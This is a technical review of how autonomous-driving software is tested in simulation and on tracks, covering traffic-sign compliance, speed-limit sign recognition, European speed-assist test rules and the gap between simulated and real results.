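Li and colleagues tested Apollo 8.0, the open-source autopilot Autoware, and the autopilots built into the CARLA and LGSVL simulators. They found 3,962 defects in 14,506 test cases, including crashes, software failures and cars that stopped in the path of others. Junctions with yield signs had the highest share of defects:

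| Autopilot | Yield-sign cases | Crashes | Other violations | Share with a defect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo | 903 | 0 | 500 | 55% |
| Autoware | 849 | 8 | 321 | 39% |
| CARLA | 910 | 84 | 348 | 47% |
| LGSVL | 960 | 129 | 429 | 58% |

Most of the other violations happened because the ego vehicle was in the conflict area at the same time as the arriving car, or stopped there. LGSVL's autopilot did not wait safely in any of its 960 cases. Whenever it waited for the other car, it drove into the junction first and waited there.

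These shares aren't failure rates for ordinary driving, because the team deliberately concentrated its tests around the point where each car switched from waiting to going. The software is also old. The study is more useful as a record of where the faults were. They clustered around that switch, and some occurred only within a very narrow range of distances. When Apollo merged from a standstill, it crashed in some cases where the arriving car started 90 metres away, but in none where that car started 85 or 95 metres away. Tests at 40-metre intervals would have missed this.

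The same group then tested four autopilots that each use a single trained system instead of separate modules. *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Four End-to-End AI Autopilots Using CCTest* (Li, Sifakis and colleagues, 2025) reports safety problems in all four, including accidents, traffic violations and cars that left the road or took the wrong route. One of the four was InterFuser, which Saha's group also used. An agent can therefore encounter most of the arrangements that a set of rules describes and still have serious faults.

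### Does passing a hard test imply passing an easy one?

In 2024, Li and colleagues wrote that success in the most critical cases implies success in the less critical ones, so a tester needs far fewer cases. If the car merges safely with 85 metres to spare, it should also merge safely with 150. This holds only if the car's behaviour never gets worse as the situation becomes easier.

It is easy to design a car for which that is false. Suppose a car travelling at 15 m/s has two ways of braking for a stop sign. If it first sees the sign less than 20 metres before the line, it makes an emergency stop at 7 m/s². Otherwise it brakes at a comfortable 3 m/s². The distance it needs is the speed squared divided by twice the deceleration:

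- Emergency: 15² / (2 × 7) = 16.1 metres
- Comfortable: 15² / (2 × 3) = 37.5 metres

The car runs the stop sign whenever it first detects the sign between 20 and 37.5 metres away, but neither the hardest test nor an easy one reveals this. When the sign is hidden until the last 17 metres, stopping in time is nearly impossible, yet the car passes. It also passes when the sign is visible from 40 metres. When the sign is visible from 30 metres, however, the car brakes at its comfortable rate, crosses the line at 24 km/h and stops 7.5 metres past it.

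The inference is flawed because of what "harder" means. In the paper on the four AI autopilots, Li and colleagues define one case as more critical than another if a safe way to drive the first guarantees that there is a safe way to drive the second. This definition concerns only what is possible. At 30 metres a safe way to drive exists, since the car could brake at 7 m/s² as it did before, but the car fails because it chooses an unsafe one. A hard test shows that the car can find a safe manoeuvre when it has few to choose from, but an easier test gives it more choices, including more bad ones.

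A better controller would calculate the braking needed. From 30 metres, that is 15² / (2 × 30) = 3.75 m/s², only slightly above the comfortable rate. The inference is sound if the car works this way and its brakes respond as calculated. An engineer could check that the controller uses this rule by reading its code, but a trained neural network may not contain such a rule to read.

Apollo's results at the yield sign contain a real case of the same kind. These are the outcomes when it approached at 5 m/s and the road beyond the junction was clear for 320 metres:

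| Starting distance of the other car | What Apollo did |
|---|---|
| 0 to 84.8 m | Waited safely |
| 120 to 220 m | Let the other car go first, but was in the conflict area with it |
| 225 to 230 m | Went first, but stopped in the conflict area until the other car arrived |
| 240 to 320 m | Crossed safely |

By the team's formula, Apollo could have crossed safely with the other car 84.8 metres away. It waited, which was also safe. But it failed in tests where the other car was up to 145 metres farther away. A tester who ran only the critical case, at 84.8 metres, would have recorded a pass.

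The merging crash at 90 metres is stranger because the task should have been easier. Apollo merged safely when a stationary vehicle was 5 to 30 metres beyond the merge point, but drove into the side of the arriving car when the stationary vehicle was 90 metres or more away.

A tester also can't assume that a safe stop from 20 m/s covers braking from 15 m/s, even though the car passes through 15 m/s on the way down. When Apollo brakes from 20 m/s, it needs another 20.4 metres to stop once it has slowed to 15 m/s. When it starts braking from a steady 15 m/s, it needs 31.7 metres, because it builds up braking force gradually from zero. Autoware and the CARLA autopilot show the same effect to a smaller degree. Of the four, only the LGSVL autopilot does not.

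The researchers changed their position after their own tests. In their 2024 paper, they called the consistency they need "rationality" and treated it as something any well-designed autopilot must have. By July 2025, Li and colleagues had tested eight open autopilots and found that most were neither rational nor able to reproduce a manoeuvre from its intermediate states. They wrote that the assumption generally does not apply to autonomous driving systems, and concluded that nobody can currently obtain strong enough guarantees of an autopilot's essential properties. Sifakis (2026) argues more broadly in *Bringing AI to Autonomous Systems* that the reliability of today's AI agents is still limited and hard to guarantee, especially in the unpredictable physical world.

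Some cars do behave as the argument requires, at least over part of the range. Rong and colleagues tested PlanT-2 on a left turn at five settings, increasing the time before a possible collision from zero to two seconds in half-second steps. The planner succeeded more often each time. But the test covered only one planner and one manoeuvre, and Apollo's 90-metre crash would fit between two settings, since a car at 80 km/h covers 11 metres in half a second.

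The group's remedy is to build autopilots that are consistent by design. In 2024 it argued for limiting AI to perception and leaving driving decisions to conventional software, which would make testing much easier. But as Li and colleagues acknowledge, interest has shifted to systems trained end to end, which cost less to develop and avoid faults that arise when separate modules interact. Developers who choose such a system have to test the easy cases as well.

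### If coverage reached 100%

STADA works best for rules about the positions of road users. A tester can use it to find which situations named in a rule no run has reached, before anyone looks at how the car performed. Bartocci and colleagues point out that without it, developers usually have to write out the variants by hand and can easily forget one. The language Saha's group uses can express 110 of the 114 requirements for a driving agent in the relevant chapter of Virginia's traffic code, so the method could cover far more than the eight rules in the study.

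Yet full coverage would mean only that every arrangement had occurred at least once. STADA counts Apollo's approach to the yield sign, with one other car coming from the side, as a single arrangement that includes all the distances in the table above. A tester could run four simulations, all between 240 and 320 metres, and mark the arrangement as covered without seeing the fault. The arrangements also leave out darkness, rain, faded signs and any situation that needs more road users than the tester allowed. Since STADA treats each rule separately, it would not test a stop sign in the middle of a turn unless somebody had already written a rule about that.

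The critical-case method is strongest at choosing speeds and distances, where STADA is weakest. Every test has a safe response, so a failure points to a fault in the driving software rather than an unfair test, provided the simulated car brakes and accelerates like a real one. If the car is also consistent, the method needs far fewer tests. For merging, the team ran about 250 combinations of distances at each of Apollo's four starting speeds, but a consistent car would need only the few nearest the boundary.

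Even a perfect score would cover only the situations the team chose to analyse. The study did not test speed-limit signs, because they apply to driving along a road, a situation the researchers set aside as simpler. It had no stop signs, roundabouts or four-way intersections, and its tests involved only a few vehicles and no pedestrians or cyclists. To make the results repeatable, the team changed how Autoware schedules its modules, switched off an option that lets Apollo run several tasks at once, and fixed the random settings of the other two autopilots. The software in a real car may run less predictably, so the same test could end differently when repeated.

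A developer could use both methods, taking the list of arrangements from STADA and then varying speeds and distances within each one, from the hardest feasible case to easy ones. Fifteen arrangements, each tested at four speeds with 250 combinations of distances per speed, would take 15,000 simulations, about as many as Li's group ran in 2024. Testing this way would probably have caught Apollo's behaviour at the yield sign.

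It would still leave most of the original count untested. Three of the nine rules in Saha's study involve a stop sign, and two of the four types of test in Li's involve a yield sign. Neither study was designed to test any of the 561 pairs. The 2024 tests also bypassed perception, because the simulator gave each autopilot data about its surroundings.

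## Speed-limit signs seen through a simulated camera

TrafficSignBench and Li's group both bypassed perception. Testers can include perception by rendering a virtual camera's view and giving the images to the software that has to find and read the signs.

A study from Seoul National University of Science and Technology, *Validation of Speed Limit Sign Recognition System in Virtual Environments* (2024), tested a recogniser based on YOLO ("You Only Look Once"), a neural network that finds and labels objects in a single pass over an image. The team also wanted to check the test method itself, a step they say most earlier work neglected. They tested the recogniser on varied virtual data and on real data, and found that its performance in the virtual tests closely matched its performance in real conditions. They concluded that simulation is a possible way to validate such a system. The abstract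 doesn't give a figure for the match, the name of the simulator or a pass mark.

A recogniser can score the same on real and simulated signs while misreading different ones. Suppose it misreads 10 of 100 real signs and 10 of their 100 simulated copies. It scores 90% on both, but the errors may fall on different signs, and by chance only about one sign would be misread in both sets. The simulation would then give what *The Reality Gap in Automated Driving Systems Testing* calls false confidence about nine signs and false alarms about nine others.

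Parallel Domain (2025), a company that sells simulation software, designed a stricter comparison. It took a detector trained on real photographs and ran it on simulated stop, yield and speed-limit signs. It then compared the results for each type of sign with those on real images and examined the detector's failures.

### Setting up the virtual camera

*Video frame feeding approach for validating the performance of an object detection model* (Jayan and Muruganantham, 2024) uses CarMaker, a commercial driving simulator, to build a road with signs, buildings and traffic. The virtual camera sits behind the windscreen, and the tester sets its position, angle, field of view, image size and frame rate.

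The simulator sends each frame with the simulation time and a list of the signs. A program removes noise from the frame and adjusts its contrast and brightness. A version of YOLO trained on photographs of German signs then labels the signs it finds, and the oracle compares these labels with the simulator's list for the same moment. Nobody has to mark the signs by hand, and the tester can change a clear day to a foggy night without waiting for the weather. Yamauchi's *Virtual Simulation Environment for Traffic Sign Recognition Systems* gives similar reasons for Mazda's decision to build a virtual test environment: the number of test conditions had grown, and testing them all with real vehicles took enormous time and money.

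Jayan and Muruganantham report an accuracy of over 95% at 30 frames per second for signs within 130 metres. Their approach raised accuracy by 2% to 5% in cloudy, foggy and night-time scenes. It includes cleaning up the images, so a car would get this benefit only if its own software cleaned them up in the same way. The fog and darkness were simulated, although the paper's full title refers to "real-world conditions".

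Whether a score is per frame or per sign also matters. At 30 frames per second, a car that has a sign in view for one second gets 30 chances to read it. If it misreads 5% of frames at random, a majority vote over the 30 will almost never be wrong. But if it reads 95% of signs correctly in every frame and the other 5% in none, voting doesn't help, and the car gets one sign in 20 wrong. The accuracy per frame is 95% in both cases. The second pattern is the greater concern because fog, dirt and fading tend to affect all the frames of a sign together.

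### From the sign to the brakes

The simulator first has to render the sign as a real camera would record it. *Synset Signset Germany* (2025), which presents a dataset of artificial sign images, warns that a recogniser can overfit to signs that are oversimplified or lack variety. Distant signs are particularly difficult because they cover so few pixels. If a camera has 1,920 pixels across a 60-degree view, a sign 60 centimetres wide appears about 40 pixels wide at 25 metres but only 9 at 110 metres. Real lenses blur the image and real sensors add noise, so a virtual camera without blur or noise makes distant signs too easy to read.

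Next, the software has to detect the sign, which a lorry, a branch or snow may hide. *Traffic Sign Detection and Recognition for Autonomous Driving in Virtual Simulation Environment* describes a detector trained and tested entirely on virtual images. It did well in good light and weather but sometimes missed objects in snow. It also sometimes failed to tell one speed limit from another, which is an error in the next step, classification.

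*Real-time Speed Sign Recognition Method Using Virtual Environments and Camera Images* (Song, Kim and colleagues, 2023) describes a method that reads speed limits digit by digit. It finds the sign, cuts out the digits and identifies each one with a network trained on virtual images. It also uses the sign's height in the image to estimate its distance. Both the digit reading and the distance estimate can go wrong in ways that a simulator with clean, standard signs would not reveal. A shadow over the second digit could cause the network to read 50 as 5. If the software assumes that every sign is 60 centimetres high, it will estimate that a 90-centimetre sign 60 metres away is only 40 metres away.

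Impossible readings do occur on the road. Thatcham Research, a British organisation that tests cars for insurers, drove three cars with speed-limit displays, and all three showed limits that are not legal in the UK (Awan, 2026, *Real-world testing reveals weaknesses in intelligent speed assist approval framework*). The displays showed 5, 10, 15 and 100 mph several times. Thatcham's engineer recommends filtering out such values. That would be easy, but it wouldn't help when a car reads a 60 as a 50, since both are legal limits.

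A car can also read a sign correctly but get the limit wrong, because the sign may apply to an exit lane, a parallel service road or only to lorries. Jayan and Muruganantham's oracle would accept these readings, because it checks whether the software identified the sign, not whether the limit applies to the car being tested. Testing for this error requires a simulated road with several lanes or carriageways, signs that apply to only some of them, and an oracle that has data on where each sign applies.

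Many cars also have a map of speed limits, which may disagree with the camera. Suppose the map gives 100 km/h and the camera reads 60. If the 60 is for new roadworks, a car that follows the map will drive 40 km/h too fast. But if the sign belongs to the service road, following the camera will make the car brake for no reason in fast traffic. Awan notes that false limits can cause harsh braking or acceleration when the display is linked to adaptive cruise control, which sets the car's speed. To test how a car resolves these conflicts, the simulator needs a deliberately outdated map as well as a camera.

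Small error rates add up along this chain. A car might detect 97% of signs, read 97% of those correctly, be right 97% of the time about whether they apply, and resolve 97% of map conflicts correctly. If every sign involves such a conflict, the car will have the right limit for 0.97⁴, or about 89%, of signs. A test of detection and classification alone would give 94%. Neither figure includes the last step, the planner slowing the car in time.

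### How far away must the car read the sign?

Suppose a car travelling at 100 km/h (27.8 m/s) has to be down to 60 km/h (16.7 m/s) when it reaches the sign. It takes one second to read the sign and start braking, then slows at a gentle 2 m/s². The distance it needs is the distance it covers during the delay plus the braking distance:

27.8 × 1 + (27.8² − 16.7²) / (2 × 2) = 27.8 + 123.5 = 151 metres.

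Braking harder or reacting faster shortens this, but not by enough to make the task easy:

| Delay | Slowing at 2 m/s² | Slowing at 3 m/s² |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 s | 137 m | 96 m |
| 1 s | 151 m | 110 m |
| 2 s | 179 m | 138 m |

Recognisers don't always work at such distances. Park tested a newer version of YOLO on images of Korean road signs. Its mean average precision, a score that reflects both missed signs and false detections, was 89.4 out of 100 for signs up to 25 metres away but fell rapidly at around 33 metres. With a one-second delay, a car that first reads the sign at 33 metres has only 5 metres left when it starts to brake. Even braking at 3 m/s², it passes the sign at 98 km/h and doesn't slow to 60 km/h until 77 metres beyond it.

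With a sharper camera or a narrower lens, software can read signs more than 33 metres away. Jayan and Muruganantham's range of 130 metres would be enough for a car that brakes at 3 m/s² after a one-second delay, but their 95% figure is for all signs within that range, and the rate may be lower for the most distant ones. A more useful test would record the distance at which the software first settles on the right value, then have the simulated car brake from there.

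A map can give the car the speed limit well before the camera can read the sign, so a late reading often does no harm. Temporary signs are the exception, because they may not be on the map.

### Recognisers on real and damaged signs

*SignRAG* (2025) measured how much accuracy a sign recogniser loses on real roads. The system looks up the most similar signs in a reference database, and a generative model makes the final choice. It correctly identified 82% of 181 real signs of 20 types, photographed from a vehicle in varied light and from different angles. Its accuracy was about 13 percentage points higher in the ideal setting.

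The correct sign was the closest match in the database only 63% of the time, but it was among the five closest 96% of the time. So the system nearly always found the correct sign but had trouble choosing it from the candidates. The 82% is an average over five runs on the same 181 signs. Repeating the runs doesn't reduce the uncertainty from the small sample, which alone is five or six percentage points either way.

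Testers can also combine a real car with simulated signs. For *Vehicle in the Loop Testing of Traffic Sign Recognition Systems* (2024), researchers at Széchenyi István University in Hungary fastened a Lexus to a set of rollers, put a 75-inch television in front of its camera and played a CarMaker simulation that kept pace with the wheels. The car's own system recognised all six signs on the simulated road, five showing speed limits and one marking the end of the limit.

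The team then added a second television to cover more of the camera's view, which should have made the scene more realistic. With both screens, the car missed the first sign, a 30 km/h limit, every time the team ran the test, and the team found no explanation. The car might have a weakness that also appears on real roads, or the screens might have caused the error. Repeating the same video can't show which. Even the earlier run without errors is weak evidence of the car's reliability, because six signs without a miss only show, at 95% confidence, that the failure rate is below 39%.

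Most simulated signs are in better condition than real ones. A method called AdvWT shows how much damage can matter. It alters signs so that they look naturally worn but fool recognition software. According to Automotive Testing Technology International, 32 people rated the altered signs nearly as natural as real damaged ones. Researchers tested the method against eight types of recogniser, using two sets of sign images. The attacks almost always succeeded against small networks such as ResNet-18 and MobileNet, and they also worked against transformers, a newer type of network. Alterations designed for one recogniser often fooled others, so an attacker might not need a copy of the car's software.

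These success rates show that a sign that looks merely old to a person can be unreadable to a car. They don't measure how often ordinary wear causes errors, because AdvWT searches for the wear that does the most harm. Printing, distance and daylight can blur an alteration that works in a digital image, so the researchers also printed ordinary and altered speed-limit signs and photographed them indoors and outdoors at different distances and angles.

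Simulation works well for testing tilted or partly hidden signs because the tester can turn a sign one degree at a time, or move a branch across it, until the recogniser fails. A sign turned 60 degrees away from the camera looks half as wide, so its width at 110 metres drops from nine pixels to four or five. Electronic signs are harder to simulate. Their lamps often flicker too fast for people to notice, but a camera with a short exposure can capture some of them while they are off, leaving part of a digit missing from the image. The simulator won't reproduce this effect if it renders the sign as a steady glow.

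### Scenes rebuilt from recorded drives

Traditional simulators build streets from hand-made models, so the signs, road surfaces and lighting can look artificial. Newer simulators start from a recorded drive. A program adjusts a three-dimensional model of the street until images rendered from the recorded camera positions match the original photographs. It can then render the street from positions the recording car never occupied. Unlike a replayed video, the rendered view changes when the ego vehicle brakes or moves over, which makes closed-loop simulation possible.

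For sign recognition, the main benefit is a more realistic background. The rebuilt street includes the real street's shop fronts, posters, shadows and half-hidden poles, and modellers rarely think to add all of these. A recogniser that mistakes round advertisements for speed-limit signs might never make that error on a modelled street without such advertisements.

The method works less well away from the recorded path. If the recording car stayed in the right lane, the program has to estimate how a sign on the left looks from close up, and small errors can smear the digits. The method also reproduces only the signs and weather recorded on the drive, so testing snow or a different speed limit requires editing the scene, which makes it somewhat artificial again.

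*The Reality Gap in Automated Driving Systems Testing*, a survey of 235 studies, points out that an image is still synthetic even if the program that made it learned from real photographs. A more realistic image doesn't guarantee that the car will drive as it would on the road. Only 61 of the studies reported more than one of four types of measurement: sensor images, driving behaviour, vehicle dynamics and safety outcomes. To validate a simulated copy of a street for speed-limit tests, a tester would need to check at least that the car reads the same signs at the same distances as it did on the real street.

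### What a car may get wrong in the European road test

European law requires a real drive to test intelligent speed assistance, a simpler system than autonomous driving. It reads the current speed limit and shows it to the driver, and either warns a driver who exceeds the limit or tries to hold the car's speed down. The driver can override the system and remains responsible for obeying the limit. *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2021/1958* (2021), amended in 2023, specifies how to test it.

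The test drive is 400 kilometres long, on a route agreed between the manufacturer and the authorities. It can end after 300 if the score has settled. City streets, rural roads and motorways must each make up at least a quarter of the distance, and at least 15% must be in the dark. The system passes if it has the correct limit for at least 90% of the total distance and at least 80% of the distance on each type of road. It may use both its camera and a map.

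A system can therefore be wrong for 40 kilometres and still pass. It can also make many errors if each one is short. Suppose the route has 100 kilometres of city streets with 60 school zones, each 300 metres long, and the system misses every one. It is wrong for 18 kilometres, so it scores 82% in the city. If it makes no other errors, it scores 95.5% overall and passes the drive.

The requirements also leave out many of the difficult cases:

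- Signs that are faded, bent, cracked or vandalised badly enough to affect how they look.
- Signs that leaves, snow or dirt cover even partly.
- Fog, heavy rain, snow and blinding sunlight.
- Signs that the car can see clearly for less than a second.
- National limits that change with the weather, the time of day or whether the car is towing a trailer. The system may assume the most common case.

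Thatcham's tests show how far the choice of measure affects the result. Its team, which according to Auto Express spent more than three weeks driving, calculated the score by distance and also by event, meaning how often the car had the right limit when the limit changed:

| Car | Correct by distance | Correct by event |
|---|---|---|
| Best of three | 98.39% | 90.3% |
| Worst of three | 91.3% | 74.3% |

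The worst car got 25.7% of the speed-limit changes wrong but only 8.7% of the total distance, which put it above the European pass mark for distance. Its errors must have been concentrated on short stretches or corrected before the next change. Both are plausible for a car that misses a sign and relies on its map until it sees another.

Euro NCAP, which publishes safety ratings for new cars, has also adopted the second measure. Its draft rules (Euro NCAP, 2024) give points for accuracy above 80% by distance and separate points for accuracy above 80% by event. The worst of Thatcham's cars would earn only the points for distance. ETSC's *Euro NCAP* (2026) reports that from 2026 Euro NCAP checks speed-limit accuracy on real roads instead of only on a test track. But the rating is voluntary, so a car can go on sale without those points.

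The European regulation also allows long delays. The system may take until two seconds after the car passes the sign to determine the limit. If it controls the speed, it has another 1.5 seconds to start adjusting it, and may slow the car by no more than 3 m/s². A car going 100 km/h can travel 97 metres past a 60 km/h sign during these two delays, and then needs at least another 82 metres to slow down. It may therefore not obey the limit until about 180 metres past the sign. That may be acceptable for a system that assists a driver who can see the sign, but a car that drives itself would be speeding for that whole distance.

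Simulation can replace some of the European tests. Besides the 400-kilometre drive, the system has to recognise at least three signs that show a number and at least three that either imply a limit or end one. The numbered signs must be in positions that aren't in the car's map, so that the car has to detect them itself, as it would at new roadworks. The Commission lets the manufacturer and the testing body replace these short tests with a laboratory procedure that they have shown to be equivalent. It has no such provision for the long drive, although the testing body may accept the manufacturer's own data for parts of it. Testing a car on rollers in front of a television could be an equivalent laboratory procedure, but the Hungarian team would first have to find out why the Lexus missed the 30 km/h sign.

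## Repeating simulated tests on a track

The Hungarian team put a real Lexus in front of a simulated road, but to find out whether a simulated result also holds on a real road, researchers have to run the same test in simulation and on a road. Fremont, Kim and colleagues did this with a self-driving car at a closed test site in California, in *Formal Scenario-Based Testing of Autonomous Vehicles* (2020). They tested only one situation, a right turn across the path of a hesitating pedestrian. The site has stop, yield and speed-limit signs, but the team did not check whether the car obeyed them. The study still matters for sign tests because it gives the simulated result and the track results for each test case.

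### One right turn, simulated 1,294 times

The car was a 2018 Lincoln MKZ with cameras, a laser scanner and Apollo 3.5, an early version of Baidu's driving software. The team scanned the site and built a copy of it in the LGSVL simulator. It then described the scenario in Scenic, a programming language for scenes with random elements. The car and the pedestrian always started from the same places, and the simulator drew three values at random:

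- The pedestrian set off 7 to 15 seconds after the car, walking at 1 m/s.
- The pedestrian walked 4 to 7 metres before hesitating.
- The hesitation lasted 1 to 3 seconds.

A run was unsafe if the centre of the car ever came within 2.5 metres of the centre of the pedestrian. In LawBreaker's notation for traffic laws, the requirement is G (distance > 2.5 m), and the margin is the smallest distance minus 2.5 metres. The car's centre is 2.1 metres from its front bumper and 0.95 metres from its side. Some "unsafe" runs were therefore not close calls, because a pedestrian at the limit is 0.4 metres from the bumper if in front of the car, but 1.55 metres from the door if beside it.

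About 2% of the 1,294 simulated runs were unsafe. The team plotted the results and chose seven test cases for the track. Two (F1 and F2) were unsafe in simulation. Three (M1 to M3) were safe, but small changes to their values led to unsafe runs. The other two (S1 and S2) were safe, and so were the runs with similar values. The team left out a second group of unsafe runs, which had long starting delays, because the track equipment could not easily reproduce them.

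On the track, a motor pulled a pedestrian dummy across the road on a low platform. The platform could not start by itself at the right moment, so someone started it by hand at the end of a countdown. Setting up took about eight people half a day, and about 25 runs took another half-day.

### The 23 track runs

The team ran each test case two to five times. These are the closest distances between car and pedestrian, in metres, with unsafe runs in bold:

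| Test case | In simulation | On the track |
|---|---|---|
| F1 | **2.23** | **2.06**, **2.24**, 4.02, 6.19 |
| F2 | **1.91** | **2.44**, 3.24, **1.58**, **2.24** |
| M1 | 4.05 | 7.20, 7.89 |
| M2 | 4.78 | 3.40, 8.01, 14.38, 8.05, 8.48 |
| M3 | 5.85 | **1.94**, 6.36, 5.73 |
| S1 | 5.45 | 2.79, 8.50, 7.85 |
| S2 | 5.95 | 6.36, 9.00 |

In the first run of F1, the car braked, then repeatedly inched forward while the dummy hesitated, and hit it. Counting every track run against the simulated verdict for its test case gives:

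| | Unsafe on the track | Safe on the track | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsafe in simulation | 5 | 3 | 8 |
| Safe in simulation | 1 | 14 | 15 |

Fremont and colleagues report that 62.5% of the cases that were unsafe in simulation were also unsafe on the track, and 93.3% of those that were safe in simulation were also safe on the track. The simulated result was correct for 19 of the 23 runs, while predicting "safe" every time would have been correct for 17.

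The simulation did help to find dangerous cases. If its verdicts were unrelated to the track results, such a lopsided split among the 23 runs would occur less than 1% of the time. But that calculation treats the runs as independent, and they came from only seven test cases. Three of the seven produced at least one unsafe track run, including both that were unsafe in simulation. Chance alone would put both among the three one time in seven.

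The sample provides even less evidence about how far to trust a simulated pass. One unsafe run in 15 is compatible with a true unsafe rate of up to 28% at 95% confidence. For S1 and S2, where all five runs were safe, the upper bound is 45%.

A large margin in simulation did not guarantee a large margin on the track. The minimum distance in the M3 simulation was 5.85 metres, larger than in S1, which the team had classed as robustly safe. But M3 produced a very near miss on the track.

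Even a small share of wrong passes would matter because passes are so common. About 1,268 of the simulated runs were safe. If 1% of them would have been unsafe on the track, the simulation would have missed 13 dangerous cases, about half as many as it found. To show that the share is below 1%, the team would need about 300 matched track runs without a wrong pass, or around six days of driving at its previous pace. The runs would also have to be a random sample of the simulated passes, but the team picked its cases by hand.

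### Why the track differed from the simulation

Some of the disagreement came from the test equipment. If the person at the switch started the dummy half a second late, its position relative to the car differed from the simulated pedestrian's. To remove this effect, the team took four runs with accurate position records, worked out when and how the dummy had actually moved, and used those values to simulate each run five more times.

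It compared the car's paths in two ways. The Skorokhod distance measures the worst mismatch in space or time, so two paths are 1 apart if they differ by a metre at one point, or if one follows the other exactly but a second late. Dynamic time warping averages the mismatch over the whole path.

| | Worst mismatch (metres or seconds) | Average mismatch |
|---|---|---|
| Track against simulation | 5.1 to 10.9 | 0.9 to 1.4 |
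| Simulation against its own repeats | 1.1 to 3.7 | 0.2 to 0.4 |

A simulated pass could guarantee a pass on the road if the worst mismatch were known to be small enough. If engineers had shown that the real car always stays within 0.3 of the simulated one, a car that halts 0.6 metres before a stop line in simulation would also halt before the line on the road. With a mismatch of 5, the real car might halt more than four metres past the line. Fremont and colleagues conclude that their simulation was not accurate enough to support guarantees about the real car.

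They suggest several causes for the remaining gap:

- Vehicle dynamics: the simulated car turned more sharply than the real one, possibly because the simulator did not properly model a slight uphill slope.
- Starting position: Apollo refused to set off from the real car's starting point in the simulator, so the team had to move it slightly.
- Perception: the simulated laser scanner returned fewer points than the real one, and the camera images were synthetic.
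- Timing: Apollo ran on different computers in the car and in the simulator.

The team did not measure how much each of these contributed. Timing probably explains much of the variation between repeats, because the simulator always behaves the same way but Apollo exchanges data with it without waiting for a fixed step.

The team also replayed the six unsafe track runs to find what went wrong. It attributes four to planning, usually because Apollo kept switching between giving way and going first. In another, Apollo wrongly predicted that the pedestrian would walk around the car. The collision was a perception failure: Apollo did not detect the dummy for at least a second, so a test that gave the planner a finished description of the scene could not have reproduced it.

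An expert interviewed by Song and colleagues described another source of timing differences, which is that a neural network can behave differently after engineers convert and compress it to fit the car's computer. A simulation that uses the original network therefore tests slightly different software from what the car runs.

### A simulated car that brakes too well

A vehicle in LGSVL could go from 10 m/s to a standstill in less than 3.5 metres, according to Li, Sifakis and colleagues (2023), in *Simulation-based Validation for Autonomous Driving Systems*. That takes a deceleration of more than

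10² / (2 × 3.5) = 14.3 m/s².

An ordinary car on a dry road can brake at perhaps 8 to 10 m/s². At 8 m/s², it needs 6.25 metres to stop from 10 m/s. If the driving software detects a stop sign when the car is only 3.5 metres from the line, the simulated car still stops in time and the oracle records a pass. A real car with the same software would cross the line at 24 km/h and stop almost three metres past it.

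This defect affects only tests in which the software brakes very hard. In the yield-sign tests described earlier, Apollo took 31.7 metres to stop from 15 m/s, an average deceleration of 3.5 m/s², which any roadworthy car can achieve. But a stop-sign test should catch software that brakes late and therefore hard. Testers can guard against the defect by having the oracle reject any run in which the car brakes harder than the real one can.

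In the same study, Li and colleagues found other defects when they sent four of the simulator's own vehicles to an all-way stop. A central scheduler decides which vehicle goes next, so the vehicles don't apply the rules themselves. If several arrive together, they go in the order in which the simulator created them, instead of giving way to the vehicle on the right. The zone that the scheduler treats as the junction is also too small and off-centre, so the scheduler sometimes lets a second vehicle in before the first has left, and rotating the same arrangement of vehicles by 90 degrees could change the verdict from fail to pass.

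These faults could spoil a test even if the ego vehicle uses different software. For example, the ego vehicle might reach an all-way stop at the same moment as a simulated car on its left. The ego vehicle has priority and sets off, but the other car goes too because the simulator created it first. If the two collide, the oracle may record the ego vehicle as at fault even though it obeyed the rule.

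### Two simulators, two verdicts

Running a scenario in a second simulator costs much less than taking it to a track, and a disagreement between the two proves that at least one simulator is wrong about the real car. *SimFusion* (Sorokin, Dinler and colleagues, 2026) ran 592 scenarios in both simple and detailed simulators. The simple ones gave the driving software the exact positions of obstacles and used simplified vehicle physics. The verdicts matched in 78.5% of scenarios for one driving system, Autoware Mini, and in 62.3% for another, FrenetiX.

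The 78.5% agreement is less impressive than it sounds. Two simulators that each reported failures in an independently chosen random 10% of scenarios would agree 82% of the time, because most scenarios would pass in both. In *SimFusion*, the simulators agreed mostly on passes, and both reported a failure in only 1.7% of scenarios.

The team then trained a program to predict where the simulators would agree, so that the search could save time by running those scenarios in the simple one. This combined search found about twice as many failures as a search using only the detailed simulator. But when the team reran a sample of the scenarios that had passed in the simple simulator, this time in the detailed one, 20% failed in an emergency-braking test and 16% in a motorway test. When another vehicle cut in front of the car, searches using only the simple simulator ran 3,675 tests and found no failures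 that also occurred in the detailed one. An average search using the detailed simulator found 129 failures in 320 tests.

MetaDrive, the simulator behind TrafficSignBench, is one of the simple simulators. The benchmark's scores can still be right, because whether a planner chooses the legal branch at a fork depends little on tyre physics. Results on collisions or stopping at a line would need more checking.

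Detailed simulators can disagree as well. In *Simulator Ensembles for Trustworthy Autonomous Driving Systems Testing* (Sorokin, Biagiola and Stocco, 2025), a lane-keeping system drove the same 70-metre road with three bends in three simulators, staying in its lane in one and leaving it in the other two. Across the study, only 47% of the failures found with a single simulator also occurred in the others. A search that ran every scenario in two simulators and favoured scenarios that failed in both raised this to 70%.

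The three researchers call a failure valid if it occurs in all three simulators. This is a sensible way to choose which failures to investigate first, but the simulators may share a mistake. If they all draw every stop sign clean and upright, their agreement is not evidence of how the vehicle responds to faded signs. A failure that occurs in only one simulator may also be real, if only that simulator models the effect that causes it.

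### The same test, run ten times

The same simulated test can also give different results when repeated. Osikowicz, McMinn and Shin, in *Simulation Nondeterminism and Its Impact on Flaky Tests for Autonomous Driving Systems*, ran the 220 Bench2Drive scenarios ten times each in CARLA, with TransFuser++ driving. In 96 scenarios (43.6%), the number or type of violations changed between runs. In one motorway scenario, a neighbouring car sometimes got ahead of the ego vehicle before cutting in and caused a severe crash. In other runs it was still behind, and the ego vehicle recovered from a lighter collision and finished the route.

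All 220 scenarios varied at least slightly when repeated, and in 217 the difference appeared within the first three observations the simulator sent. The researchers therefore attribute the variation mainly to how CARLA sets up a scenario. Tiny differences at the start then grow as the vehicles react to one another.

In MetaDrive, only 3 of 1,000 scenarios gave varying results when repeated, but those tests used a different driving system and easier scenarios. A simple simulator can produce the same wrong result every time, so repeatable results aren't necessarily realistic.

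The number of stop-sign violations did not vary across the CARLA runs, while the number of collisions with vehicles varied a great deal. This might mean that stop-sign tests are repeatable, because stopping at a line depends less on other traffic, but the count would also be constant if the car never ran a stop sign. The evidence is also limited because only one type of Bench2Drive scenario is explicitly about a stop sign. When two cars reach an all-way stop at almost the same time, the test's verdict depends on their exact arrival times, so it could easily change from run to run.

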